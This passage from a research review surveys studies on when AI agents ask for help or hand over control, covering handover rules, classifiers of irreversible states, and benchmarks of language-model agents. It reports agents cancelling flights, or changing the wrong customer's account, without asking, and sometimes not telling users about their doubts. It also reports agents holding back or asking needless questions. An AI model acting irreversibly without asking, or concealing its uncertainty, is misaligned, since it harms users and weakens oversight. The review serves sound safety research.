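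Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods. The simplest always hand over, never hand over, or toss a coin at every step. Another hands over at random with a tuned probability. Five methods hand over when the novice's confidence falls below a threshold, and differ in how they calculate confidence from the network's output. Deep SVDD instead detects unfamiliar inputs. It trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point, and hands over when a new input lands too far from that point.

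Most of these methods need a threshold or a probability, which the designer has to choose without the expert. Danesh and colleagues choose it by simulating the handover on the training tasks, with a less-trained copy of the novice in the novice's role and the real novice in the expert's. The simulation requires an estimate of how badly the novice will do on the test tasks. They left out environments where they could not make a copy that was weak enough in the right way, so the 19 environments they report are the ones best suited to this approach.

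### How far the best rules fall short

No method performed best in more than three of the 19 environments. Handing over control at random, with a tuned probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The confidence rules did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments.

To estimate what an ideal rule could achieve, Danesh and colleagues trained coordination policies by reinforcement learning on the test tasks themselves, with the expert present. In the box-packing task, the worst of these policies scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best ordinary method. In the other four robot tasks, the trained policies outscored the ordinary methods by at least 21 to 40 per cent, depending on the task.

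Poor thresholds explain little of this gap. When Danesh and colleagues replaced the rehearsal with a test under the true conditions, the scores hardly changed, except in two games. When they instead trained the candidate policies on the test tasks, the scores rose substantially in ten of the 19 environments. A threshold on a single number seems too crude a rule. The trained policies also did better in 15 environments with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal signals. A network trained only to act may therefore not encode its own uncertainty in an easily readable form.

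The ordinary methods came close to the ideal in three environments, including the one with lava. With lava, the novice tends to be unsure in the same places where a wrong step is fatal, so a rule that detects doubt also detects danger. This supports the assumption that a learner can tell when it needs help, but only for tasks where doubt and danger coincide, and the robot tasks are harder to reconcile with that assumption.

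A coordination policy has to pick out the particular steps on which the novice would fail, which can be much harder than noticing that the environment as a whole has changed. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, found that simple statistical models could detect changes in a simulated walking robot's dynamics, such as its torso becoming three times heavier.

These results are consistent with the theorem of Plaut and colleagues, because their agent collects the mentor's answers in the environment where it acts. A coordination policy in YRC-Bench doesn't learn after deployment, so nothing makes it ask less over time. The tasks are also episodic, so a rule that occasionally lets the novice die can still score well.

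### Learning which states are irreversible

The novice in YRC-Bench never finds out which states are traps. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) let a learner ask a person about this directly. Their method, PAINT, is meant for robots that practise for long periods without supervision. A state counts as irreversible if the robot cannot get back from it to the starting situation, for example after knocking a mug off the table. The person can label a state as reversible or irreversible and reset the environment.

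Labelling every state would take too long, but every state after an irreversible one must also be irreversible, so the person only has to find the first irreversible state. They do this by repeatedly labelling the middle of the stretch where it may still lie, as in the search for the braking cut-off. For a run of 25,000 steps, this takes at most 15 labels.

The labels have two uses. First, any action that leads to an irreversible state gets a value lower than the environment's worst rewards could produce, so the robot learns to avoid such actions. Second, the labels train a classifier to predict whether a state is reversible. The robot asks for a reset when the classifier's predicted probability that its current state is reversible falls below one half.

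The request thus comes after the mistake, when the mug is already on the floor if the classifier is right. Between the request and the reset, the robot may take random actions to collect more examples of irreversible states. In a maze task, leaving out these random actions slowed learning. Such exploration makes sense only if the person can repair whatever the robot does.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks.

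| Task | Irreversible event | Resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | Fixed, every 500 steps | 3,260 |
| Moving a mug | Dropping it outside a boundary | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running "half-cheetah" | Flipping onto its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

In the mug and peg tasks, the robot trained with PAINT for 3 million steps and needed up to 15 times fewer resets than with earlier methods. One earlier method, Leave No Trace, requests a reset whenever the robot fails to return to its starting position. Another, MEDAL, has no rule for requesting resets and used only ten, but it made no meaningful progress. In the running task, PAINT needed about as many resets as a version given a label at every step showing whether the robot had flipped over, but that version used 3 million labels. In the maze, two older safety methods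 used 200,000 labels, one for every step.

The experiments support the idea that a learner can recognize irreversible states from a modest number of human answers, and the robot asked for fewer resets as training went on. But they cast doubt on any assumption that it can do so without entering such states. All the classifier's examples of irreversible states were ones the robot had reached, and a person then repaired the damage. Kosoy's agent avoids entering such states by observing which actions the mentor never takes.

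Xie and colleagues also bound the harm done by an inaccurate classifier. If its estimate is never off by more than δ in any state, the policy it leads to loses at most

2δ(R + ε)/(1 − γ)²

in discounted reward, where R is the range of possible rewards per step, ε is the extra penalty for irreversible states and γ is the discount factor. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and a negligible ε, the bound is 20,000δ. Since no policy can lose more than 100 here, the bound is informative only if δ is below 0.005 in every state, including those the robot has never visited. This is nearly as demanding as the perfect distances that Plaut and colleagues assume.

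The trained classifier was far less accurate than that. In the maze, it marked nearly everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including harmless areas. This mistake helped, because the robot had no need to go there. Mistaking an irreversible state for a reversible one is more serious, because the robot will then be slow to ask for help. This may happen if a new kind of irreversible state first appears late in training.

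### Questions that language models fail to ask

A language-model agent uses tools for a user, for example to edit files or book flights, and can ask the user questions in plain language. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents notice when they lack information that only a person can supply. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a task might ask how many "quick pit stops" there were in motor races without defining "quick". The agent could ask about a missing fact through a tool that stood in for a knowledgeable colleague.

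The table gives the results for the database tasks as percentages. A missed request is a gap the agent never successfully asked about, and a needless request is a question unrelated to any gap. Success means solving a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Missed requests | Needless requests | Success with all facts given | Success when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86 | 45 | 86 | 5 |
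| GPT-5.4 | 77 | 46 | 86 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 64 | 89 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 46 | 91 | 39 |

On the programming tasks, the models missed 64 to 77 per cent of the gaps and solved 1 to 9 per cent of the tasks. The agent must resolve every gap to succeed, so the probabilities of resolving each one are multiplied together, as survival probabilities are in the theory of avoiding catastrophe. If it finds each of four independent gaps with probability 0.6, it finds all four 13 per cent of the time.

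These models date from early 2026 or before, but *PersonaCUABench* (2026) includes newer ones. When users asked for information, they often left requirements unstated. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23 per cent of these tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 per cent, while every other model asked in at most 5 per cent. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53 per cent were about one the user had already stated.

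In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, the agents usually had to start work before they could see what was missing. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61 to 11 per cent. Reading a database is harmless, so the agent can safely explore it to find out what it doesn't know, but in an environment with traps, exploring could itself be the fatal action.

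Training can improve how well a model asks questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. After training, the model missed fewer gaps, asked fewer needless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa.

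### Judging an action and taking it

When a question about pit stops goes unanswered, the result is a wrong number that someone can correct later. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested actions that may be permanent. In one pair of scenarios, the agent is told to clean up generated files. It would move a file to the trash in one scenario and permanently delete it in the other. Ten models judged whether to go ahead. Making an action irreversible lowered the share of cases in which they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. The models therefore respond to irreversibility, though some of the pairs also differed in other ways.

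The models chose to act in 20 to 59 per cent of the cases where most of the three human judges thought they should have held back. They held back in 19 to 29 per cent of the cases where most of the judges thought they should have acted. The judges were students who often disagreed with each other, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The models asked for permission much less often when carrying out a task than they called for it when judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5 per cent of judgments to 4.2 per cent of tasks, and it fell for all ten models. Pochampally could not identify the cause, because the test in which models carried out tasks also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission.

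Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found a similar lack of caution when models carry out tasks. They gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out and the other contained a reason to refuse or ask. The models correctly went ahead with 81 per cent of the safe versions and held back on 59 per cent of the others. They were no more careful when the task would change something than when it only involved getting information. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the reason to refuse or ask appeared only during the task, the agent had already seen it in 74 per cent of the failures.

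The theorems on mentors assume that an agent will ask for help whenever its test indicates that it should, but a language model can recognize a problem and carry on anyway. Some models stop sooner when they have an explicit way to hand over the task. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), two GPT-5.6 models made 10 or 11 more tool calls on average after seeing enough evidence of an insurmountable obstacle, but only two to four when they had a tool for handing the problem to a person. Other models largely ignored the tool, and encouraging its use risked handovers for faults that the agent could have fixed.

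Explicit rules work even better, when someone can write them. In Pochampally's tests, three models given an explicit policy on when to ask decided correctly in at least 97 per cent of cases. This supports the approach of the proofs, in which a fixed rule determines when the agent asks.

### When nothing looks unfamiliar

Even a good rule for handing over control works only if the agent has information that triggers it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to perform irreversible actions, such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation. In some runs, two reservations matched the name. The agent could not know which one the user meant, so it should have asked before cancelling either. The table shows how often agents acted, in per cent, for each kind of result their search tool returned. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1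 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| Search result | 36 earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation fits | 80 | 96–100 |
| Two fit, and the tool shows both | 20 | 0 |
| Two fit, and the tool shows one and a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Two fit, and the tool shows one and a note that others may match | 79 | 3–14 |
| Two fit, and the tool shows one with no sign of the other | 79 | 93–100 |

The newest models always looked up the second reservation when they saw a count of two, and then never acted. With no sign of a second reservation, they cancelled the first almost every time. The note made them cautious even when only one reservation fitted, which protects the user but leads to needless requests.

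Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can do better in the last case. If the agent can read only the same information whether one reservation fits or two, it must be equally likely to act before asking. An agent that cancels before asking 95 per cent of the time when one reservation fits will do so just as often when two fit. A more cautious prompt lowers both rates equally. For the same reason, no learner can do well in both of Kosoy's environments.

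This is more a problem for the assumption of full observability than for any assumption about the learner's skill. Even a perfect test for unfamiliar states would let the agent act, as it would when the surgical robot's camera can't see the artery.

The same thing can happen in a realistic task. Zhao and colleagues modified a test in which agents serve an online shop's customers. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode, whom the shop's search tool returned first. Thirteen earlier models changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of the conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth. In runs where the user knew the street address, the earlier models completed only 12 per cent of the tasks, compared with 66 per cent when there was one such customer. A search tool that required a matching street address before showing any account raised completion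 to 66.5 per cent and made changes to the wrong account impossible, as long as the user gave the right address.

Making an action reversible did not remove the problem. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier models a tool for restoring the record, the models that had been holding back acted more often. But of the 12 models that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. The tool helps only if someone notices the mistake, and the user often had no reason to look for one.

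Asking also fails if the answer does not resolve the doubt. In the shop test, the two newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these changes followed an answer that fit both accounts, and none followed an answer that identified the right one. The theory assumes that the mentor's answer is the right action, but a user who gives only a name and postcode that both customers share has not told the model which account to change.
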